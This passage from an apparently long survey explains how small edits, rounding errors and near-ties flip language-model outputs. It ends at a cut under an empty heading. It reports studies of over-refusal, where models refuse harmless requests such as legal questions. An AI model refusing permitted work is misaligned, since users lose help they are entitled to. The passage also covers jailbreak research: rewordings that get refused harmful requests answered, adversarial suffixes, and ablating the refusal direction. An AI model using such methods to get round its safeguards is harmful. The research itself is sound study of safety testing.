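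Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find where each model's predictions for the two versions begin to differ. This technique applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, which gives a provisional prediction of the next token. In pairs that flipped, these predictions first differed about two layers earlier than in stable pairs. In Mistral-7B, the predictions for the two versions were 1.7 times as far apart in flipped pairs as in stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as far apart at the last layer. A difference can therefore grow within a single pass, before the model outputs a different token.

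This growth predicts flips only weakly. The share of layers at which the difference increased distinguished flipped pairs from stable ones with an AUROC of 0.68 in Mistral-7B and 0.56 in Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance. Copying a single layer's activations from the run on the original problem into the run on the edited one restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flips for Llama-3-8B, but in only three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The analysis covered only the position of the answer, so it would miss a divergence earlier in the solution.

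Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, followed a change through the written reasoning. They deleted each word of a prompt in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original response. They then asked the model which of the influential words mattered. From the words it called irrelevant, they picked the most influential, usually a connective, pronoun or similar word, and set its stored keys and values to zero. The model then wrote a new response with greedy decoding.

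Although the intervention targeted an influential word, another language model judged that only 29.4% of Qwen-3.5-4B's altered responses on GSM8K differed substantively in their reasoning, for example in an intermediate quantity or an operation. The final answer changed in 23.0% of the altered responses. It went from wrong to right in 13.5% and from right to wrong in 4.6%, and most of the other changes were from one wrong answer to another.

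These rates don't carry over directly to text edits. The altered word stays in the prompt, and later words may already contain information about it. An average word would also have less influence than the ones the researchers selected. The three larger models in the study gained 1.1 to 1.5 points of accuracy on average, compared with 3.9 for this one, which suggests the intervention affected them less.

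In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues deleted words from a partly written response and found that one deletion reversed another near-tie between possible next words. After "While they are not a", the model's most likely next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered that to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely, at 12.1%.

### Rounding errors in identical prompts

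A flip doesn't require any edit at all. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of an addition depends on its order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by He and Thinking Machines Lab, gives a simple example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. A graphics processor adds up millions of products for every token, and the order of addition can change with the number of requests it is processing together. The logits for a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab consider this the main reason commercial services give varying answers at temperature zero. They sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote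 the operations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If two logits in that range differ by less than 0.125, rounding can make them equal or reverse their order. In the 32-bit format FP32, the spacing is about 0.000002. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same competition problems in different hardware configurations, always with greedy decoding. With BF16, more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere between configurations, but with FP32 only 2.2% did.

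Long answers make such differences likely even if each token is very stable. If rounding reverses the choice at one token in a thousand, the chance that an answer of 2,000 tokens remains the same is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

so about 86% of such answers would diverge.

Du and Khan (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. The two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. They then recalculated the logits in FP32 whenever the logit margin was small, which raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. This confirms that rounding at near-ties causes many of the differences. But the method stopped helping when the processor handled eight or more requests together, because most of the error then came from earlier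 layers.

### Three regimes of tiny perturbations

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied how rounding interacts with small changes to the input embeddings. They moved the embeddings of a prompt by a distance ε in various directions and measured the change in the network's final vector. Their results fall into three regimes:

- In the constant regime, the perturbation is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is identical down to the last bit. (An activation plateau is much wider.)
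- In the chaotic regime, the perturbation survives and triggers different rounding errors, which determine how far the output moves. The direction of the perturbation hardly matters.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and directions to which the network is more sensitive have larger effects.

The boundaries between the regimes depend on the number format and the input. For one prompt in FP32, the output of Llama-3.1-8B stayed identical for perturbations up to about 10⁻¹⁰. When the perturbation was increased in tiny steps, the median step changed nothing, but the average ratio of output change to input change was in the millions. The ratio can be this large because the steps are so small. A jump of only 0.0001 divided by a step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a ratio of a million. On ordinary test prompts, the final vector moved very little,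 and the logit margin hardly changed.

The flips came from a different experiment, in which researchers perturbed the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two most likely next tokens were almost tied, then varied the embeddings around that point by up to 10⁻⁸. The top token changed between about 16% of pairs of neighboring points on their grid, forming hundreds of separate patches. Rounding therefore makes the choice erratic near an exact tie. The experiment doesn't show how often real prompts come that close to a tie, and replacing a token moves the embedding many millions of times farther than these variations did.

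Another result from Islam and colleagues suggests that the irregularity comes from the arithmetic, not the function the network approximates. A single measurement gave a slope above 900 in a direction where the derivative implied about 615. When they averaged repeated runs with a little added noise, the estimate settled close to 600. They also suggest that rounding explains why teams of AI agents failed on 23% to 31% of tasks in earlier studies, but they didn't test any such teams.

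### Whether language models are chaotic

In physics, a system is chaotic if its behavior never settles into a repeating pattern and tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially, although the system stays within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures that growth. If δ(0) is an extremely small initial difference and δ(t) is the difference after t steps, then

‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ · e^(λt)

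Differences grow when λ is positive and die out when it is negative. With λ = 0.1 per token, for example, a difference of 10⁻⁷ would reach 1 after about 161 tokens.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this pattern in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They slightly changed the embeddings of a prompt and compared the resulting answers under greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the model at first wrote the same tokens, and the distance between the internal states of the two runs could even shrink. When one token differed, the distance jumped. Exponential curves fitted these data poorly, and the researchers say they couldn't obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. They still interpret the jumps, along with other patterns in the internal states, as a sign of chaos.

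The jumps are weak evidence of chaos, because choosing the top token produces them in any model, chaotic or not. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, however long the text becomes, and normalization bounds the inputs to each layer. As long as two runs write the same tokens, the difference at any position therefore can't exceed a fixed multiple of the original perturbation, though that multiple may be large, so it can't keep growing exponentially with the length of the text. Sustained growth requires a changed token, and a small enough perturbation changes none unless there is an exact tie. Under the strict definition, ordinary greedy decoding therefore doesn't have a positive Lyapunov exponent, even if small, finite changes often alter the text.

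Jaca and colleagues found something similar when they restricted how far back the model could attend. With windows of intermediate length, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt fell outside the window before it had changed any token choice. By then, the window held the same generated tokens in both runs.

Chaos in the strict sense does occur if a model receives its own output in continuous form. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, replaced the chosen token with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The model then read this average after a fixed prompt, produced a new one, and so on. At temperature T, one step is

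F(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · eᵢ, with p(x) = softmax(z(x)/T)

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and z(x) are the logits. Depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network, the loop either settled into a repeating text or wandered without a detectable period and with a positive exponent. Both occurred in models from three families, including one with 70 billion parameters. The derivative of the loop shrinks toward zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and it can be large when several tokens compete. Near-ties are therefore important in this system too.

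To test how rounding affects the loops, Jones ran each one twice and changed only the batch layout, meaning how the processor grouped the calculations. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two runs drifted clearly apart for 190 of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model, at about the rate expected from the loops' exponents. For 182 of 192 repeating loops, the two runs stayed together for all 1,500 steps because the feedback damped the rounding errors. In BF16, the errors were so large that the runs separated within one or two steps for almost all loops of both kinds.

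Jones points out that this loop differs from ordinary generation, in which the context grows and the model reads back actual tokens. He also tested whether chaos affects ordinary sampled answers to multiplication problems. Accuracy was 7.1 points lower on prompts with chaotic loops, but the gap vanished once he accounted for problem difficulty. The evidence supports calling some continuous feedback loops chaotic, but ordinary text generation only resembles chaos. Forks where two tokens are nearly tied are enough to explain its known behavior.

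### Different wording and different conclusions

Two answers can share no sentence and still reach the same conclusion, and for most purposes the difference in wording is harmless. A rounding error or an irrelevant word matters more when it changes the conclusion. Du and Khan count two texts as different if even one token differs, so their rates of 49% to 100% are weak evidence of how often the conclusion changes.

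Jones measured changes in the final answer itself. The table shows how often a different batch layout changed it. Soft Thinking is a method that feeds averaged embeddings back into the model during reasoning.

| Procedure | Correct answers | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Thinking, additions, Qwen2.5-0.5B at T = 1 | 24% | 56% |
| Soft Thinking, additions, Qwen2.5-0.5B at T ≈ 2.5 | 94% | 0% |
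| Soft Thinking, additions, Qwen2.5-7B at T ≈ 2.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Soft Thinking, GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 22–30% | 21% |
| Ordinary greedy reasoning, GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 2.3% |

Rounding changed many answers where the procedure worked badly and few or none where it worked well. This fits the idea that answers fork only where the model is uncertain, although the addition test had only 96 problems, all with two-digit numbers.

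Three reasoning models were less stable on GSM8K. With ordinary sampling, changing the batch layout altered 10% to 22% of their answers. All 132 of these changes occurred when at least one run reached its limit on reasoning or answer length, and none occurred in the 477 cases where both runs finished. Part of the instability may therefore come from cutting off the text, since two equally sound lines of reasoning can have different lengths. When Jones retested one of the models with a longer limit, 17% of its sampled answers still changed.

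Rounding errors can matter more on harder problems. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition varied by up to 9% between hardware configurations. That is about three of the 30 problems, enough to change which of two similar models scores higher. Answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens, so two runs that reach the same conclusion can require very different amounts of computation.

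## Small edits that switch a model between refusing and complying

Whether a model refuses or answers a request is among the most consequential aspects of its behavior, and it is a yes-or-no matter except when the model answers partially. A small edit can move a prompt across the boundary between those the model refuses and those it answers, in either direction. One alarming word can make a model refuse a harmless request, which researchers call a false refusal or over-refusal, and rephrasing a harmful request can make the model answer it.

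### Equal refusal rates, unequal consistency

Safety evaluations usually report a refusal rate, the share of test prompts that a model refuses. The rate doesn't show whether the model treats different phrasings of the same request alike. Suppose a test contains 2,000 harmless requests, each phrased five ways, for a total of 10,000 prompts. Two models each refuse 500 prompts, so both have a refusal rate of 5%. Model A refuses all five phrasings of 100 requests. It is too strict about those requests, but rewording never changes its decision. Model B refuses one phrasing of each of 500 requests, so its decision depends on the wording for a quarter of all requests.

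The variance formula that Romanou and colleagues applied to right and wrong answers explains why the rate is not enough. If a model refuses a share s of the phrasings of a given request and a share p of all prompts, then

p(1 − p) = variance of s between requests + average of s(1 − s)

The left side, p(1 − p), depends only on the refusal rate p and is 0.0475 for both models. The last term, which measures inconsistency within requests, is 0 for model A and 0.04 for model B. The refusal rate limits this inconsistency to p(1 − p) but doesn't determine it.

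A refusal rate also doesn't show which requests a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from prompts about biological research, found that models with similar rates can refuse different prompts. DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively (−0.23 to −0.33) with those of all four Anthropic models in the test, so it tended to refuse prompts that they answered.

### Contradictory refusals in ParaGuard

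*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measures consistency directly using ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from three public benchmarks and had each one reworded five times, for example by changing the vocabulary or formality, or by making a keyword softer or harsher. Automatic filters kept rewordings that were similar in meaning to the original, differed enough from it in their characters, and scored in the middle range for apparent risk. They ran nine models at temperature zero and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't".

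For each refused prompt r, they looked up the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They gave each pair of an answered prompt a and the refused prompt r a score:

score(a, r) = 0.4 · drift + 0.1 · probability shift + 0.5 · perplexity contrast

Drift is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity contrast measures how much the two prompts differ in overall predictability to the model. The confusion index of the refused prompt is the average of the five scores. A model's confusion rate is the share of its refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and its confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index. The table shows six of the nine models.

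| Model | Refusal rate | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.1% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in how consistently they refuse. The example of models A and B shows that this is possible, but the evidence from Mistral and Qwen is weaker than the two percentages make it look.

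Much of the contrast comes from the threshold of 0.75. The two models' average indexes differ by only 0.067, but the threshold is just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. If the indexes were normally distributed with these averages and spreads, the confusion rates would be about 37% for Mistral and 1% for Qwen. With a threshold of 0.65, they would be about 99% and 72%.

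More seriously, the index doesn't count contradictions. Every refused prompt gets a score, even if the model refused all its paraphrases, because the nearest answered prompts can come from other requests. All three parts of the score also grow as two prompts become less alike, and two identical prompts would score zero. A high index therefore means that a refused prompt differs a lot from its answered neighbors, but the clearest contradiction would be two nearly identical prompts with opposite outcomes. Counting the groups of paraphrases that contain both refusals and answers would be simpler and more direct. That count would still include some legitimate differences, because the filter for meaning accepted any cosine similarity of 0.60 or more, and a harsher keyword can change what a prompt asks for.

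Anonto and colleagues also report that refusals of risky-looking prompts are more coherent than refusals of low-risk paraphrases. For Mistral 7B, the confusion rate was 28% for risky-looking paraphrases and 59% for one group of low-risk paraphrases, but 27% for another low-risk group. The number of characters a paraphrase shared with the original separated the high rates from the low ones. Each percentage is based on only 11 to 32 refusals.

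### Variants of requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, counted how often rewording a refused request changed the outcome. Heverin started with harmful requests that the models had refused (66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o) and tested 25 variants of each. The variants gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail requested, added a limit, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin read each reply and classified it as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

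GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variants and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But for 31.8% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those to GPT-4o, the model partially or fully answered at least one variant, which the study calls a refusal escape.

These shares depend on the number of variants, because each additional one is another chance for an escape. If every variant had the same 4.4% chance of escaping refusal by GPT-4o, the share of requests with at least one escape would be

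1 − 0.956²⁵ ≈ 67%

For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives about 74%. The observed shares are less than half as large, so the escapes were concentrated in a minority of requests, which escaped refusal about four times in 25. The rest were refused every time.

Heverin summarizes this with refusal boundary entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of the outcomes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of refusals, partial answers and full answers. The entropy is 0 if all variants have the same outcome and about 1.58 if the three outcomes are equally common. A request with 20 refusals and 5 full answers has an entropy of 0.72. The median over requests was 0 for both models. The study also reports the entropy of all outcomes pooled together, 0.346 for GPT-4.1 and 0.293 for GPT-4o. That pooled value has the same weakness as a refusal rate, since it depends only on the overall shares.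 Only the entropy of individual requests measures local inconsistency.

The type of request mattered more than the style of the variant. GPT-4.1 did not refuse 24% of the variants of requests for ransom notes, and GPT-4o did not refuse 16%. Both models refused every variant of the requests for malware code. The totals suggest that only a few of the requests were for ransom notes, so those percentages are uncertain.

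Some escapes may also have been correct responses. A variant that asks only for a general, non-operational description is a different request, and a careful general answer to it can be harmless. Heverin also selected requests that had been refused once, but did not measure how often the unedited requests would be refused over 25 repetitions. Without that control, some of the escapes could be due to chance.

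### Single words, stated roles and the order of options

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested single-word edits on harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse. In each prompt, they found the word whose removal most lowered an internal measure of refusal and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful association. They sampled ten answers to each version. Across eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, the replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. As a control, they also replaced a word with little influence, which changed the rate by at most 2 points.

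The control makes it unlikely that just any edit would have helped, or that the models would have answered more often on a second attempt alone. But the researchers picked an influential word in each prompt, so the 3 to 28 points overstate the effect of replacing a word at random.

Adding a word can also make a model refuse a harmless prompt. Zhang and colleagues took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and appended words with especially strong effects, mostly slurs and terms for sexual or violent crimes. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It is doubtful that the edit preserved the meaning, since an unexplained slur at the end of a question would puzzle a human reader too.

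Context that users add to help the model can also make it refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) added sentences such as "I am a defense lawyer" before harmless questions about crime and similar subjects. Refusals increased significantly in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, all small enough for a law office to run on its own computers. They hardly changed in Qwen 3, which refused almost nothing. In a second test, the models had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss court judgments. When the prompt mentioned work for a supreme court, Llama's refusal rate rose from 19% to 69% in English but only from 26% to 29% in German.

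The largest switch comes from swapping the order of two options, which adds no information to the prompt. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble with even odds. In one task, the model plays an AI system that chooses what share of decisions it may make without human review. The sure option is a fixed share, and the gamble leads to either a much larger share or a smaller one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, refused this task on 89% of calls when the prompt listed the gamble first and on 1% when it listed the sure option first.

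The task was one of 21 in the main test, and the paper singles it out, so it is probably an extreme case. Opus 5.5 also refused up to a third of calls in some sets of purely numerical gambles, so sensitive subject matter can't explain all the refusals.

A safety filter may cause the switch, rather than the language model. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the refusals to such a filter, which returned a refusal code without a reason. A safety filter can be a separate classifier that checks the prompt or the reply and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. If so, the 88-point difference reflects the classifier's boundary, and Opus 5.5 might have answered under both orders. Golikov and colleagues also suspected safety filters when Claude Opus 4.6 refused scrambled math problems. The user sees a refusal either way, but a filter's refusal is not evidence about how smoothly the model responds.

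### Rewordings that barely change refusal rates

Unlike Opus 5.5, its predecessor Claude Opus 5 and the related model Claude Sonnet 5 never refused on the same tests (0 of 17,750 calls and 0 of 18,150 calls), so the order of the options made no difference to their refusals. A small edit can't switch a model between refusing and complying if the prompt is far from the boundary between the two.

Distance from the boundary may also explain why the effect of wording depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals by models told to adopt a persona. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, several models refused more often if the prompt did not insist on an answer. Without that insistence, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time. When the task was to decide how two sentences relate logically, changing the prompt made little or no difference, possibly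 because logic exercises seldom resemble anything that developers train models to refuse.

Kucherenko and colleagues reworded the sentence that stated the user's role, and the effect on refusals varied by model. Llama 3.1 refused 11 of 200 prompts with one wording and 12 with the other, and 15 and 16 in another comparison. Apertus's refusals changed more, from 34 to 57 in one comparison and from 29 to 55 in the other. The researchers conclude that the exact phrasing does not significantly affect their results, which fits Llama better than Apertus.

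Llama's steady counts, like a stable accuracy, don't show how many individual responses flipped. Anywhere from 1 to 23 flips could produce the counts of 11 and 12, so they show only that the rewording didn't make the model stricter or more lenient overall.

### The refusal direction

Inside the network, the tendency to refuse varies by degrees. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, measured it with the residual stream at the fixed tokens that follow a user's message and precede the reply. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

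r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They calculated this vector for every layer and each of these token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector led to refusals of harmless requests, and removing its direction from the activations led to compliance with harmful ones. The strength of the refusal signal in an activation x is the component of x along r:

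refusal signal = x · r / ‖r‖

This suggests that a model refuses when the signal exceeds some threshold, and flips when an edit moves the signal across it. The distance to that threshold would then play the same role as the logit margin. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this account. They derived a similar direction from pairs of harmful and neutral words, and found that synonyms that lowered the signal along it more also reduced refusals more. In Qwen3.5-4B, late MLP blocks contributed 73% of the shift that harmful words caused. MLP blocks also produced the sharp boundaries that Shinkle and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 Large, but nobody has shown that the two effects are related.

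Treating refusal as one signal with one threshold is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53° to 66°), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Arditi and colleagues also caution that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

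### The refusal cliff

In a reasoning model, the refusal signal has time to change between the prompt and the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed it through the written reasoning with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. The probe is a logistic regression:

refusal score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the last layer's vector at one token position, and w and b are values learned in training. Yin and colleagues trained it on 256 examples, which were refusals of harmful requests and normal replies from a set of ordinary conversations. Each example supplied the vector at its final token. The probe then classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

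Yin and colleagues applied the trained probe to every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's score climbed, stayed high for much of the reasoning and then dropped steeply over the last few tokens, which belong to a fixed marker between the reasoning and the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

The cliff appeared in versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which were better at refusing harmful requests, showed little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. In the models with a cliff, cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Disabling the 3% of attention heads that worked most strongly against refusal reduced the share of harmful outputs to below 10%.

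The high score during the reasoning may not mean that the models were about to refuse. All the refusals in the probe's training data were replies to harmful requests, and all the normal replies came from ordinary conversations, so the probe may have learned to detect a harmful subject as much as an approaching refusal. The experiment with attention heads shows that the signal at the end of the reasoning affects behavior, but it doesn't establish what the earlier scores mean.

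The refusal cliff describes how a score changes from token to token within one response to a fixed prompt, so it isn't evidence about the effect of editing the prompt. A model with a steep cliff could still behave consistently by complying with every phrasing of a harmful request, and a model without a cliff could switch from refusing to complying when one word of the request changes.

### Adversarial suffixes and the worst case

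The edits so far were ones a person might make, or small samples of such edits. An attacker can instead search for an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request and is usually meaningless to people. The request doesn't change, so the model should still refuse. Such a suffix proves that some nearby prompt flips the model from refusing to complying, even if the model refuses almost every ordinary phrasing.

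*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports that, at the last tokens before the reply, successful suffixes draw the model's attention away from the harmful instruction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also tend to weaken the refusal signal. Random strings generally don't weaken it. When Arditi and colleagues appended them to 128 harmful instructions, the refusal signal in a small Qwen model remained high.

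Random tests are a poor guide to the worst case because there are so many possible strings. A suffix with 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

different token sequences. Suppose that a tester appends a million of them, chosen at random, to a harmful request and the model refuses every time. When N random tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. Here that means at most three strings in a million cause a flip, which still leaves room for

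0.000003 × 10¹⁰⁰ = 3 × 10⁹⁴

strings that do. More computing power barely helps. A billion tests per second since the Big Bang would amount to about 4 × 10²⁶ tests, and if all of them ended in refusal, there could still be about 7 × 10⁷³ successful strings.

Random testing can therefore put an upper bound on how common harmful flips are, but it gives almost no evidence about whether one exists. An attacker needs only one and doesn't choose strings at random. Ruling out every suffix would take a proof that covers all of them, which robustness certificates aim to provide. The existence of an adversarial suffix is also weak evidence that typing errors or ordinary paraphrases will flip a refusal.

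### How many phrasings a safety test needs

A model's refusal of one prompt is weak evidence that it will refuse similar prompts. Every request in Heverin's study had passed a single-prompt test, but about three in ten failed on at least one of 25 variants.

A short calculation shows how the evidence grows with the number of phrasings. Suppose that a share q of the phrasings of a harmful request would get an answer. The chance that n randomly chosen phrasings all meet a refusal is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest q that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

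q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Phrasings tested, all refused | Largest plausible share that would get an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits are based only on the results of the test. If earlier tests have shown that a model treats most requests consistently, as they did for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, one refusal is more informative than the first row suggests. The limits also apply only to phrasings like those in the test. Passing a test of 299 paraphrases written by another language model doesn't show how the model would respond to slang, a request in a different language or an adversarial suffix.

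Testers with a fixed budget can best estimate the overall refusal rate by testing as many different requests as possible, with one phrasing each. To estimate consistency, they need at least two phrasings per request, which leaves room for fewer requests. In the earlier example, models A and B have the same refusal rate, but the share of pairs of phrasings with different outcomes would be zero for A and 10% for B. If the model samples its answers, testers also need to rerun each phrasing to measure how often the outcome changes by chance. For a commercial service, they should record whether each refusal was text from the model or a code from a filter, because retraining the model won't fix an inconsistent filter.

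## Explanations that approximate the model by a linear function

Many tools explain a model's output with a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of input features that approximates the model near one input. If a model refuses a harmless request, for example, a developer can use the surrogate to estimate how much each word contributed to the refusal. Each word gets a single number, so the result is easy to read. But the surrogate can only be accurate if the effects of the words roughly add up, and they may not in a model that switches abruptly between refusing and complying.

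### Fitting a weighted sum to deleted words

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs only the model's outputs. For a text x with d words, it works in four steps:

1. Draw many random masks z, each a list of d zeros and ones, and delete the words marked 0.
2. Run the model on each shortened text and record the output f(x_z), such as the probability of a refusal.
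3. Give each shortened text a weight π(z), which is larger the more the text resembles the original.
4. Fit an intercept w₀ and one coefficient per word, so that the sum matches the recorded outputs as closely as possible.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the objective that the last step minimizes. With the intercept written out, it is

Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − w₀ − w·z)² + Ω(w), summed over all masks z

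where Ω(w) is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small or few.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes its numbers from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in a set S remain. To find the contribution of word i, start from the empty text, add the words one by one, and note how much the output changes when i arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

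φᵢ = average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the set of words that came before i. Exact calculation requires the output for all 2ᵈ subsets, so for longer texts the software estimates the average from a sample.

SHAP divides the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty text among the words, so the Shapley values always add up to that difference. This is true of any function, however abruptly it changes, so SHAP doesn't require the model to be locally linear. LIME's linear function is used to predict the outputs for other versions of the text, and its coefficients are only as good as those predictions.

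### Why no weighted sum can handle "not bad"

Suppose a model gives "not bad" and its three shortened versions the sentiment scores in the second column of this table. The other columns show what two additive explanations predict.

| Text | Model's score | Least-squares fit with equal weights | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | −0.875 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| "bad" | −2 | −1.125 | −0.25 |
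| "not bad" | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

For any weighted sum g, the coefficients cancel in the expression

g(not bad) − g(not) − g(bad) + g(empty) = 0

For the model, the same expression is 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.5, so no choice of coefficients can reproduce all four scores. This value is the interaction between the two words, as Qin and colleagues define it.

Least squares and SHAP both give "not" a coefficient of 1.25 and "bad" a coefficient of −0.25. The least-squares fit is off by 0.875 on every score. SHAP matches the scores of the full text and the empty text exactly, but is off by 1.75 on the score of each word alone.

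LIME gives more weight to similar texts, which can even change the sign of a coefficient. If it gives the empty text no weight, it can fit the other three scores perfectly, with coefficients of 3 for "not" and 1.5 for "bad". "Bad" now seems favorable because deleting it from "not bad" lowers the score. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", where additive methods attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". These attributions fairly describe the effect of deleting either word alone, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

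### How much the interactions matter in practice

Kang and colleagues measure the quality of a surrogate f̂ with

R² = 1 − Σ(f̂ − f)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f is the model's output on a masked text and f̄ is its average over all masks. They test each explanation on 10,000 random masks. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the "not bad" example, the least-squares fit has an R² of 0.35 and SHAP has one of −0.31.

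Negative R² values also occur with real models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cite an R² below zero for SHAP, so they compare their method with an additive regression, which predicts better than SHAP. They replaced random words, sentences or image patches with a mask in tasks that included film reviews and questions about long passages, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. As the number of masked inputs grew, the additive regression stopped improving, while a surrogate with interactions kept improving and reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully on average.

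Few of the enormous number of possible interactions are strong. Butler and colleagues train decision trees to imitate the model on masked inputs, then extract the strongest interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the trees' accuracy. The search works because a strong interaction among several words usually comes with strong interactions among subsets of them. Applying the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B let the researchers remove more heads than the additive regression did.

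These results concern large changes to the input. Each mask removes a random half of the features on average, so a 300-word review loses about 150 words. A weighted sum that fails on such inputs might still predict the effect of deleting one or two words. Adding interactions may also make an explanation change more when the text is reworded, since Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the most sensitive to edits.

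### Explanations based on broken text

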